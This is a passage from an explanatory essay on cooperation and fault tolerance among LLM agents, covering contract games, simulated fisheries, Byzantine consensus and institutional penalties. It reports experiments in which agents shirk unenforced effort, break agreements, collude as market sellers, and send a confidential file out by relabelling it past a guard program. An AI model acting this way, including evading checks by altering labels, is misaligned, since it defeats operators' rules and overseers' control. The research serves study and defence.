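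### Contracts that cannot mention effort

Huang and colleagues then tested five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B) in 27,000 one-shot games. Half were prisoner's dilemmas and half were stag hunts, a type of assurance game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no instruction about whose payoff to pursue.

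In half the games, each player also chose between high and low effort, which the contract could not mention. In one scenario, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Outsiders can see results, such as abuse reports and high-profile incidents, but not how much work each company puts into its safeguards.

The agents played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with an agreement that another model turned into a Python program. The program could fine a player, transfer points or replace a player's action, but it could not change the effort. The table shows how often agents reached the highest possible total payoff when effort was hidden, averaged over the five models.

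| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to serve the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Huang and colleagues put the gap under enforced contracts at 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt, though the table's averages give 61 and 66. When effort was not part of the game, both gaps shrank to 16 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.36). This fits the explanation that selfish agents shirk on whatever the contract cannot enforce. In the stag hunt with hidden effort, they cooperated 98 percent of the time under enforced contracts but reached the best total only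 32 percent of the time.

The measure counts a game as a failure even if the total payoff is only slightly below the maximum, so a gap of 60 points doesn't mean that the agents lost 60 percent of their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63 percent of what group-minded agents earned without a contract. In the stag hunt, they earned 87 percent.

The measured gap is also not the gap in the theorem. To see the difference, suppose an enforced contract makes both players cooperate, so that they choose only their effort. The paper's payoff formula then gives, for example:

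| Your payoff | Other player works hard | Other player slacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You work hard | 10 | 7 |
| You slack | 12 | 6 |

Slacking earns you 2 points more if the other player works hard, but you do better by working hard if the other player slacks. So in the best selfish equilibrium, one player works and the other slacks, for a total of 19 points out of a possible 20. The theorem is about the gap between the maximum and this equilibrium, so the unavoidable loss here is at most 1 point in 20.

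The selfish agents lost far more than that in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that much of their loss was avoidable. Some of it came from weak contracts, since 18 percent of their actions in that game were still defections. GPT-4o wrote particularly poor contracts. When told to be selfish, it reached the best total in under 1 percent of the games with an enforced contract.

The middle column of the table also complicates the paper's conclusion. Agents with no instruction about whose payoff to pursue reached the best total in about nine games out of ten once they had an agreement, even if nobody enforced it. Most of the measured gap therefore depends on telling the agents to be selfish. But the paper's sample prompt includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms," so the result doesn't show that models keep promises without being told to.

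### Contracts that left fish in the lake

The same researchers ran 900 fisheries based on GovSim, each with five agents, of whom zero to five were told to maximise the group's catch. Every month the agents could propose a rule and adopt it by majority vote. In half the runs the remaining fish doubled each month, and in the rest the growth rate varied from month to month.

Groups of only group-minded agents caught about 120 tonnes more over the year than all-selfish groups, and their fishery lasted about four months longer. A group could sustainably catch at most 600 tonnes a year if the fish doubled each month. Unenforced agreements raised the total catch by about 30 tonnes. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tonnes when the fish always doubled (p = 0.019) and had no clear effect when growth varied.

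With steady growth, the agents could have written the ideal rule of 10 tonnes each from a full lake, but they often set the cap far too low. One GPT-4o group limited each fisher to 1.5 tonnes until the stock recovered to 75 tonnes, and set no limit above that level. The agents were also slow to correct such rules, renegotiating in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was demonstrably inefficient.

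Huang and colleagues also support their claim of excessive caution with an efficiency score, which was 0.65 for groups with enforced contracts and 0.84 for selfish groups without a contract. This comparison is unreliable because the paper's formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a group that empties the lake in the first month, since an empty lake has no sustainable catch to miss in later months. Total catch is a better measure, and it also supports the claim.

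Selfish agents tried to take more than the contract allowed in 28.2 percent of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7 percent under unenforced ones. The program cut these requests down to the cap, so they did not harm the stock. The researchers interpret them as evidence that the agents intended to defect, but an agent loses nothing by asking for more if the contract only cuts its catch to the cap.

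In a small separate test, Grok-4.1-Fast played under fixed agreements, and only the statement about enforcement varied. In the one-shot games, it broke the agreement in 4 percent of cases when told that someone would enforce it and in 27 percent when told that nobody would. In the fishery, where the cap was only 3 tonnes, the figures were 51 and 85 percent. Announcing enforcement made this model comply more often, but it still broke the very strict cap about half the time.

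### Agents that value the group's payoff

Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap with prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others in their own choices. Each agent i maximises

V_i = u_i + λW,

where u_i is its own payoff, W is the total for the whole group including itself, and λ sets how much that total matters. A selfish agent has λ = 0. With a positive λ, the agent values a point for somebody else at λ/(1 + λ) of a point for itself. As λ grows, this fraction approaches 1, so even the most prosocial agent in this model values others only as much as itself.

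In the effort game above, a player who slacks gains 2 points, and her hard-working partner loses 3. A player therefore works hard if a point for her partner is worth at least two-thirds of a point to her, which requires λ ≥ 2. The contract doesn't need a way to detect slacking, because the player already takes her partner's loss into account.

The same reasoning works on the lake only if the agents know something that the rules can't use. Owners who care about the total would take 60 tonnes in a good year and 33 in a poor one, because they can see from the spawning grounds which kind of year it is. If nobody found out until after the harvest, even well-intentioned owners would not know how much to take. The paper's theorem about prosocial agents includes the condition that agents observe what they need to identify the best outcome.

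Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played simple games with no contracts and no instructions about whose payoff to pursue. Only GPT-4o's value was clearly above zero, at 4.1 or more. The other four models played much like selfish agents, though GPT-5.4-mini looked slightly more competitive than a selfish agent would be.

In the main experiments, the researchers set prosociality by prompt. The selfish fishers read that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, their reward would be 10, while the prosocial fishers read that it would be 50. A completely selfish agent that believed the prosocial prompt would also look after the lake. So the fishery results show what happens when agents pursue a shared reward, not whether an agent would give up its own reward for others.

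Other experiments show that prompts can change how much a model gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model dividing money with another player gave away 49.1 percent on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1 percent when the prompt described it as selfish. The paper also identifies features inside the model that influence these choices. Developers might eventually be able to adjust such features directly, which would be harder for a user to undo than a line in a prompt.

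More concern for others doesn't always produce a better result. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, altruistic groups of LLM agents sometimes took so little from the stock that they starved, and smaller models often survived longer when set up as selfish. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2010 proof that altruism can make traffic worse in some routing games. Those games aren't social dilemmas, so they don't contradict the theorem.

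A member who isn't prosocial is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues prove that in strict dilemmas everyone does better if all cooperate than in any selfish equilibrium, but this comparison doesn't cover groups that mix prosocial and selfish members. They concede that even a single defector can cause collapse, and that its gains outpace the others' when it has no other defectors to compete with.

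Strongly prosocial agents may encourage defection. In the paper's dilemmas, cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the others do, so such an agent keeps cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the defector then earns 3 points every round, compared with 1 against a partner who retaliates. A prosocial agent that thought ahead might retaliate to encourage cooperation in later rounds, but that cooperation would then depend on the threat of retaliation as well as on the agent's concern for others.

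Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code and admit only those with the prosocial setting. That membership rule works only if the group can see the code each agent is running and keep the others out. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, doubts that an open system can rely on moral instructions at all. Different companies and users deploy the agents, so nobody can assume that all of them receive the same instruction or will keep following it under pressure to earn more. In CoopEval, selection of this kind almost eliminated cooperation when no mechanism supported it.

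### Better monitoring and richer rules

The theorem assumes a fixed limit on what people can observe and write into the rules. An obvious response is to relax that limit, and the experiments support doing so, since the gap fell to 16 points when effort was not hidden. In the effort game, the contract could be based on the players' payoffs alone. A player who receives 12 points must have slacked while her partner worked, and a fine of more than 2 points for doing so would make working hard the better choice for both players.

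Imperfect monitoring can be enough. *How to share it out* (2017) studies a team whose members can base a contract on a ranking of their efforts, but not on the efforts themselves. It derives a rule that shares out the entire output and still gets everyone to work efficiently. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which applies when pay depends on output alone. If the hatchery's owners can prove who worked most, they may not need to measure anyone's hours or bring in a budget breaker.

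If good and poor years are equally common, a quota that follows the breeding conditions yields about 13 tonnes of fish a year more than a fixed quota of 33 tonnes. A survey that could prove to the harbour master which kind of year it is would therefore be worth up to about 13 tonnes a year to the lake's owners.

But agents may fail to use a richer set of rules. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) let LLM agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language, which can describe almost any condition. The agents left out contingencies they could have included, and they got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions. They also broke contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding this in the prompt, or pointing out that the dealings were repeated, made violations less common but often reduced value substantially. The paper concludes that agents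 will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts, whereas Huang and colleagues conclude that incentives are not enough.

Even a perfect survey would not restrain an unresponsive fourth owner. The harbour master would know that her share is 15 tonnes in a good year and about 8 in a poor one, but he would still need a gate that closes at the right amount.

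## Designing for a member who may do anything

A gate protects the lake only if it closes at the right amount, and somebody has to set that amount. If the four owners set it together, the fourth might vote for an absurd quota, tell each of the others something different, or stop answering halfway through. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s. They usually assume nothing about what a faulty member wants, and ask how many faulty members a group can tolerate.

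### Counting the votes

Suppose the four owners vote on how much each boat may take from the pool of 120 units in Borah's simulation, where a sustainable share is 15. Three vote for 15 and the fourth votes for 120. The mean is 41.25, which would let the boats take 165 units in total, more than the pool holds. The median, or middle value, is still 15.

Four votes have two middle values, and when these differ the group can agree to use the lower one. If the honest owners submit 12, 15 and 18 and the fourth submits 120, the quota is 15. If she submits 0, it is 12. She can move the quota, but not outside the range of the honest votes. This holds if fewer than half of the members are faulty. Two faulty owners out of four could both submit 0, which would set the quota at 0 and close the fishery.

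The median also gives a selfish owner no reason to exaggerate. If she wants 18 and the quota is 15, raising her vote to 120 changes nothing, and dropping it below 15 could only lower the quota.

All of this requires everyone to count the same votes. If no harbour master posts them, the owners have to exchange votes by radio, and the fourth owner can tell one neighbour 120 and another 0. If the three honest votes are 12, 15 and 18, the first neighbour works out a quota of 15 and the second a quota of 12.

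### Why it takes four to survive one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe the difficulty as a story about generals camped around a city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the rest. A procedure works if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** All loyal receivers follow the same order.
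- **Obedience.** If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

Boat owners who want to agree on a list of votes can each take a turn as commander and send out their own vote.

With three members, a single liar makes this impossible. Let Ann be the commander and let the order be either "fish" or "wait". Ben hears "fish" from Ann, but Cleo tells him that Ann told her to wait. There are two ways this could have happened:

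- Ann is honest and told both of them to fish, and Cleo is lying. Obedience requires Ben to fish.
- Cleo is honest, and Ann told Ben to fish and Cleo to wait.

Ben cannot tell which it is, so he has to fish either way. But if Ann is the liar, Cleo faces the same puzzle in reverse, and by the same reasoning she has to wait. The two honest members then do different things, which violates agreement. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, and refer them to a rigorous proof.)

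The same limit applies to larger groups. If some procedure let six members survive two liars, three people could each act as two members and so survive one liar, which is impossible. In general, **a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to survive m liars**.

Adding a fourth member, Dan, solves the problem if only one member lies. Ann sends her order to Ben, Cleo and Dan, each of them tells the other two what she said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If Dan lies, Ben and Cleo still have two true versions each. If Ann lies, the other three are honest and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. They need a default, such as "wait", in case there is no majority. If the orders are quotas, they can use the median instead of the majority.

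Larger groups relay messages in the same way but in repeated layers, one for each liar they want to tolerate, and the number of messages grows very quickly. The counts below follow from the procedure.

| Liars | Members needed | Messages to share one member's vote | Messages to share everyone's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 36,090 |

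Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If Ann sends a signed "fish" to Ben and a signed "wait" to Cleo, Ben and Cleo can show each other the two orders, see that she lied and both follow the default. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, honest members can agree however many liars there are. The median still needs an honest majority, because a signature shows who cast a vote but not whether the vote is sensible.

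A trusted noticeboard also prevents people from telling different things to different partners. *A Distributed Platform for Mechanism Design* (Apt, Arbab and Ma, 2008) describes software that lets bidders run an auction without an auctioneer. Every bidder's program calculates the result, so the auction can continue if one of them crashes. To stop a dishonest program from sending out conflicting results, each program reports to a registry, which forwards the same copy to everyone concerned. But the group must still trust the registries to be reliable, and the scheme assumes that the bidders don't collude.

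Members can even keep their votes secret. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (Beaver, 1990) gives the example of company trustees who want to hold a secret ballot by telephone but trust nobody to count it. Beaver's methods let them calculate the result together without revealing anything about the votes beyond what the result implies, as long as a majority of the trustees are reliable. The main drawback is the amount of communication required, which he reduces to a fixed number of rounds however complicated the calculation is.

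### One silent member

The procedure for four members also assumes that they can tell when a message is missing. They can't if messages can take any length of time, because an owner who hasn't answered may have sunk or may have a slow radio.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) prove in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if even one member may stop, no deterministic procedure for choosing between two options can guarantee that the remaining members ever decide. This holds even when nobody lies and every message eventually arrives. The proof assumes that there is no limit on how long a message takes and that members have no synchronised clocks.

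The proof has two steps. The first shows that some starting votes leave the result open. Suppose instead that the starting votes always fixed the result. Some combinations would lead to "fish" and others to "wait", and changing one vote at a time could turn one of the first kind into one of the second. At some point, changing a single member's vote would flip the result. But if that member stopped before saying anything, the others could not tell the two combinations apart and would have to reach the same result in both.

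The second step shows that unlucky delays can keep the result open forever. For the result to be settled at some moment, it has to depend on which of two events happens first. If the events happen to different members, their order doesn't change where the group ends up. If they happen to the same member, only that member knows the order, and it may fall silent before telling anyone. The others must be able to decide without it, so the order cannot have settled the result. So there is always a way to deliver every message eventually and still leave the group undecided.

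The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but groups can usually still agree. Fischer and colleagues mention that a group can get around it by assuming something about timing or by accepting a procedure that finishes with probability 1. They also show that agreement is possible if a majority of the members are working at the start and nobody stops later. On the lake, the simplest solution is a deadline, after which a missing vote counts as "wait". A group voting on whether to return a catch before the fish breed needs a deadline anyway. But an honest owner with a slow radio will sometimes lose her vote.

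### Rules for players who may be faulty

A programmer can make the honest machines in a network follow a procedure, but boat owners follow one only if they want to. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) deals with both this problem and faulty players. In its model, up to k players may be faulty. They may make mistakes, want to wreck the scheme or have preferences nobody expected. The other players know k, but not who the faulty players are, exactly how many there are or what they will do.

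Eliaz calls a set of strategies a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is best for her no matter what any k of the other players do, as long as the rest keep to their strategies. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 0, and when k = n − 1, where n is the number of players, each player's strategy has to be best whatever everybody else does.

Eliaz also requires that the outcome remain acceptable even if up to k players depart from their strategies. Suppose the lake's fishing rights go to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy is then to bid what the rights are worth to them, whatever the others do. But a faulty bidder who names an absurd price still gets the rights, even if somebody else values them more. The median vote does better because honest voting is still the best strategy, and a single faulty vote among four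 leaves the quota within the range of the honest ones.

His main theorem covers groups of at least three players with

k < n/2 − 1.

A group therefore needs at least five players to tolerate one faulty player, and at least seven to tolerate two. Within that limit, a planner can implement any rule for choosing outcomes that meets two conditions. First, the rule must accept any outcome that all but one of the players rank first. Second, it must satisfy k-monotonicity, which prevents an outcome's acceptance from depending on too few players. A rule that accepts anything at least one player ranks first fails the second condition, because that player may be the faulty one.

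The proof constructs a procedure. Everybody in the group knows everybody else's preferences, but the planner does not. Each player announces a full account of the group's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With five players, at most one of them faulty, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. If at least four players announce the same account and the same suitable outcome, the planner chooses that outcome.
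2. If exactly three do, the planner chooses their outcome, with one exception. If the other two agree on a different outcome, and the majority's own account implies that neither of them would gain from it, the planner chooses theirs.
3. In all other cases, whoever announced the highest number picks the outcome.

The exception in step 2 is meant to catch a lying majority. Suppose three owners claim that all five prefer a quota of 15 to one of 10, and the other two propose 10. If the claim were true, the two would lose by objecting, so their objection suggests it is false. The planner requires two objectors because a single one might be faulty. Step 3 makes disagreement unstable, since any player who wants a different outcome can announce a higher number.

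This protection requires the players to know one another's preferences, which is difficult in a large group. The procedure can also have ordinary Nash equilibria with bad outcomes, which persist if everyone believes that nobody is faulty. Eliaz argues that players are unlikely to settle on these equilibria, because each would have to guess exactly what the others believe about the faulty players. He leaves the full solution to future research.

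### Coalitions, and harm to everyone else

A Nash equilibrium can also fail when two players depart from it together. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* give an example in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1 point. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 points each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything.

When everyone chooses 0, no player gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But two players who switch together double their payoffs, and one player who switches by mistake reduces everyone's payoff to zero.

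Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define a separate protection against each danger. A set of strategies σ is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can make any of its members better off by departing together. It is t-immune if no group T of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever its members do:

u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ) for every player i outside T.

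Here τ_T stands for anything the players in T might do while the others keep to σ. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines resilience and immunity, so that k players cannot gain by colluding even while t others behave arbitrarily. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient but need not be 1-immune.

The t players need not be hostile. Abraham and colleagues cite a study of Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which users seemed to have nothing to gain by sharing. Almost 70 percent of them shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. A designer who expected everyone to be selfish would have misjudged the users who shared.

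Immunity is a very demanding requirement in a social dilemma. In the three-player public good from CoopEval, anyone who contributes can hurt the other two by stopping, so the only immune outcome in a single round is that nobody contributes. **A group cannot be immune to a member whose contribution it relies on.**

Robust equilibria are more useful when the group has to calculate something together. Abraham and colleagues show that members who exchange messages can often replace a trusted mediator, like the ones in CoopEval, by doing its calculation themselves. The group size this requires depends on what else the designer can assume. The table shows the minimum when one member may collude or cheat for gain and another may do anything (k = t = 1).

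| Condition | Members needed | Extra assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3(t + k) < n | 7 | None about cryptography or the size of the payoffs |
| 3t + 2k < n | 6 | Players want the result, and the designer knows roughly how much |
| 2(t + k) < n | 5 | Secure cryptography, with a small remaining incentive to cheat |
| 2t + k < n | 4 | Both of the above |

All four results assume that members communicate in synchronised rounds, and that the calculation would have worked with a trusted mediator. A later paper, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), proves that groups of five or six cannot always replace a mediator by conversation alone, even approximately. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, the requirement rises to n > 4(k + t), or at least nine members when k = t = 1. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern,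 2021) proves that smaller groups cannot always replace the mediator in that setting.

### Faulty and selfish members together

Another line of work, known as BAR, divides the members of a system into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. Here, an altruistic member follows the procedure even when that doesn't benefit her, whether or not she cares about anyone's welfare. A rational member departs from the procedure when that benefits her.

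Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, point out that earlier BAR systems assume a rational member cheats only if she gains no matter who the Byzantine members are or what they do. Bei and colleagues consider members who cheat if they would gain in at least one possible case, as long as the group still reaches agreement.

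Their opening example shows how such a member can exploit a procedure that handles crashes correctly. In a fishing version, three owners propose quotas of 10, 20 and 30. For two rounds, they pass on every proposal they have heard, and then they adopt the lowest. Suppose the first owner's radio dies after his 10 has reached only the second owner, who prefers 20. She leaves the 10 out of her next message, so the third owner knows of only 20 and 30, and both settle on 20. The trick is safe for her, because if the third owner turns out to have heard about the 10, she can still adopt it. But if the third owner tries the same trick, the two can end up with different quotas.

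Bei and colleagues design procedures that prevent this. One without randomness withstands collusion by two members, and a randomised one withstands collusion by all members but one. Both work despite any number of crashes. But if colluders can exchange an extra message after each round, no procedure can withstand even two colluders and one crash. Private communication between colluders is therefore a serious threat, and it is hard to prevent when people can phone each other.

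Bei and colleagues also mention the "price of malice", which measures how much efficiency a system of selfish players loses when some of its members are Byzantine. Thomas Moscibroda, Stefan Schmid and Roger Wattenhofer introduced it in 2006 for a game about inoculation against a virus.

It helps to separate malice from selfishness because malice does the most harm in groups that would otherwise cope well with selfishness. In the earlier flood bank example, selfish farmers can sustain the bank, so a malicious farmer who builds nothing wipes out a real gain. In the earlier three-player public good, selfish players contribute nothing anyway, so a malicious player does no further damage.

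In large groups, one faulty player often matters less. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, show that two classes of large games are fault tolerant without special design. One class is anonymous games, in which outcomes depend on how many players choose each action but not on which players they are. This result offers little assurance for a large fishery if one boat can land the whole stock.

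### A decision can have copies, but a stock cannot

All the procedures for agreement rely on redundancy. Several members hold the same information, so the group can lose one of them and still know what it decided. A hundred owners could agree on a quota even if 33 of them lied. But an owner whose boat can catch every fish in the lake can empty it whatever the group agrees. She can take 120 while the median vote stays at 15, and 99 honest owners are no better protected from her than three.

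Eliaz's theorem has the same boundary. His faulty players can announce anything, but the planner carries out the chosen outcome, so none of them can take fish without permission. On the lake, the equivalent is a hard limit on taking fish. Redundancy can then protect how that limit is set. If the gate closes at the median of the four owners' votes, the fourth owner cannot open it wider by voting for 120.

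An agreement procedure can ensure that everyone uses the same reading from a scale, but it cannot correct the reading if the scale is broken. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate input devices for important measurements. If three scales read 10.1, 9.9 and 0 tonnes, the median is 9.9, and the gate closes at about the right time.

Dividing the stock is the nearest equivalent to redundancy for the fish. Four closed ponds of 25 tonnes each would limit the fourth owner's damage to a quarter of the fish, as long as she could reach only one pond. Keeping her to one pond again requires a physical barrier, and an owner whose pond had a bad year could no longer take fish from the others.

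### Faulty members among language models

The theorems assume that honest members carry out the procedure correctly, which is risky to assume of LLM agents. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number by exchanging proposals and reasons. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models, and had no preference among the numbers. Even with no faulty member, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often. The larger model did better. Prompts that warned of possible Byzantine agents made groups less likely to finish, although the groups contained no such agents.

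When the researchers added a single Byzantine agent, the rate of successful agreement fell sharply, although in theory a group of 16 can tolerate five. Having enough members doesn't by itself make a group of language models fault tolerant, because the theoretical guarantee depends on the agents running a proven procedure. These agents instead proposed numbers and argued for them in ordinary language.

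*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a result that appears to contradict the classical limit of two malicious members in a group of seven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of seven LLM agents maintained consensus in most network layouts with up to six malicious members.

This doesn't refute the limit, which concerns the worst that faulty members could do. The tasks also differ, because an agent can check the answer to a mathematics problem by itself, but Ben can't check what Ann told Cleo. With six malicious agents out of seven, only one honest agent remains, so there can be no disagreement among honest members. That agent only has to stick to a correct answer while the others argue for a wrong one.

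A fishing quota could be either kind of problem. If every agent can see the stock and knows its growth rate, each can calculate a sustainable quota and ignore bad advice. If another agent supplies the figures, as the kings did when they announced the size of the pool, the agents receiving them have much less to check them against.

A faulty member can also be honest but bad at the task. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats weaker agents as faulty in this way, and compares accuracy before discussion with accuracy after six rounds. It reports the change separately for strong and weak agents, which is sensible because a rising group average can hide the harm discussion does to the strong ones. For example, if two weak agents improve from 40 to 70 percent while two strong ones fall from 90 to 80, the average still rises from 65 to 75.

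Giving one agent a special role creates another weak point. In many systems designed to survive Byzantine agents, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that several faulty leaders in a row can cause long delays. Its design has no leader, and the agents evaluate everyone's answers at the same time.

The 3m + 1 rule protects a group only while at most m members are faulty. Adding more copies of one model cannot ensure this, because a message that misleads one copy may well mislead them all. A group of 100 identical agents could then have 100 faults. Using different models makes such shared failures less likely.

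Groups of agents can avoid some of the other failures by having an ordinary program tally their votes. Each agent submits one number to the program, which publishes the median to every agent. A Byzantine agent then cannot give different numbers to different partners, and a deadline prevents it from holding up the vote by staying silent.

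## From simulated commons to AI agents in use

Groups of AI agents already share resources that can run out. Agents that work for one company may draw on the same computing budget or the same paid interface, a service that programs call for data or work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a pool of interface credits, which resets every day. No agent has a reason to hold back, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits.

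Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to solve this, because an organisation whose agents hold back loses out to organisations whose agents don't. They recommend prices, quotas or rationing, backed by automatic cut-offs. Simulations can help a company choose among these measures, as long as it knows which results depend on how the simulation was set up.

### Testing the model together with its rules

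AI developers mostly train and test one model at a time. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues that this is not enough, because agents that behave well individually can still exhaust the resources they share. It recommends that researchers test a model together with the rules it will work under, and vary the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways of repairing damage.

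They focus on sanctions, and want them to be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible rather than more numerous. For example, an agent that suddenly gets no reply from an interface may try again, which adds to the congestion. If the interface instead replies that the agent has used its share and can return in an hour, the agent or its operator knows what to do. An hour is also a moderate penalty for a small overrun, and it can be lifted if the count was wrong.

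*Institutional AI* (2026), a framework paper, also argues for shifting the focus from the single model to the whole system. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that people must keep legitimate authority over the group's goals and the risks it may take. These are arguments and research plans, and the position paper reports no experiment. Three other papers from 2026 provide some evidence.

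### Two sellers and a ladder of penalties

In *Institutional AI*, the experimental companion to the framework paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two LLM sellers in a market with two products. In every round, each seller decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The sellers can't communicate, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can still collude if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

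The researchers compared a market without rules, a market where the prompt contained a written ban on collusion, and a market with published rules and penalties. In the last of these, an ordinary program watches for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product, and moves offenders up a ladder:

- A warning costs nothing.
- A fine takes 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and at least $200.
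- A suspension stops the seller from producing for a few rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A seller can also earn a credit through two rounds of better conduct and use it to lower its fine by one step. The table covers 90 runs of each version, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
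| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly report that warnings often failed unless the environment enforced them, both in simulated markets and in competition for cheap computing time.

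The size of the fines fits Becker's deterrence condition. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that this experiment replicates, a product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity, and each seller can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. By the standard formulas, each seller earns about 1,444 a round if they compete and 1,800 if each makes only its cheaper product. Collusion thus earns a seller about 356 more a round, while the lowest fine takes 630. That fine outweighs the gain if it is imposed in more than 56 percent of rounds, and a fine at the top rate does so if it is imposed in 20 percent.

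There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. The program penalises sellers for the same two signs the researchers use to measure collusion, dominating a product and specialising in one. Two sellers who each made too little of both products would keep prices high without showing either sign, although the program also checks for quantities that stay suspiciously alike. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but fines explain part of that, so the fall doesn't show that buyers paid less. The sellers under enforcement also read a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, which may have helped along with the fines.

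Penalties were common too. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 of the 90 runs had none. So it mostly corrected sellers after they began to collude, rather than deterring them beforehand. In a market of two, suspending one seller also gives the other a monopoly.

### When a written rule was enough

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a case where a written rule worked perfectly. An agent at one company has a confidential file and a task to finish. A specialist at another company would do the job best, earning the agent 10 points, but the file may not leave the company without approval. Getting approval first earns 9 points, and using a colleague inside the company earns between 2 and 10. The study ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements, with four models.

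| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard program that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard program that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The result probably differs from the market's partly because the detailed rule names a single act and says what to do instead, while a ban on collusion covers a pattern that two sellers can drift into over many rounds. Agents also gave up less by obeying here, because asking for approval lost them 1 point in 10, while competing reduced a seller's profit by about a fifth.

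The two arrangements with no violations worked differently. Under the detailed rule, no agent tried to send the file out improperly. Under the better guard, agents tried in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt and let them choose again. They then finished the task properly in 44 of those episodes. A block that leaves the agent free to continue is a simple form of reversible sanction, though the study did not compare it with a guard that ends the task.

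The weaker guard failed because it relied on a label that the agents could change. All 22 violations occurred in scenarios where reformatting or relabelling a file could make it look unrestricted, and 18 came from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. Abdullah X built this weakness in deliberately, so the experiment shows that some models use such a weakness without being told to look for one, but it doesn't show how often real systems have one.

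Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. Although the workflow has several roles, only one language model made decisions in each episode, so this part of the study is about one agent and its rules.

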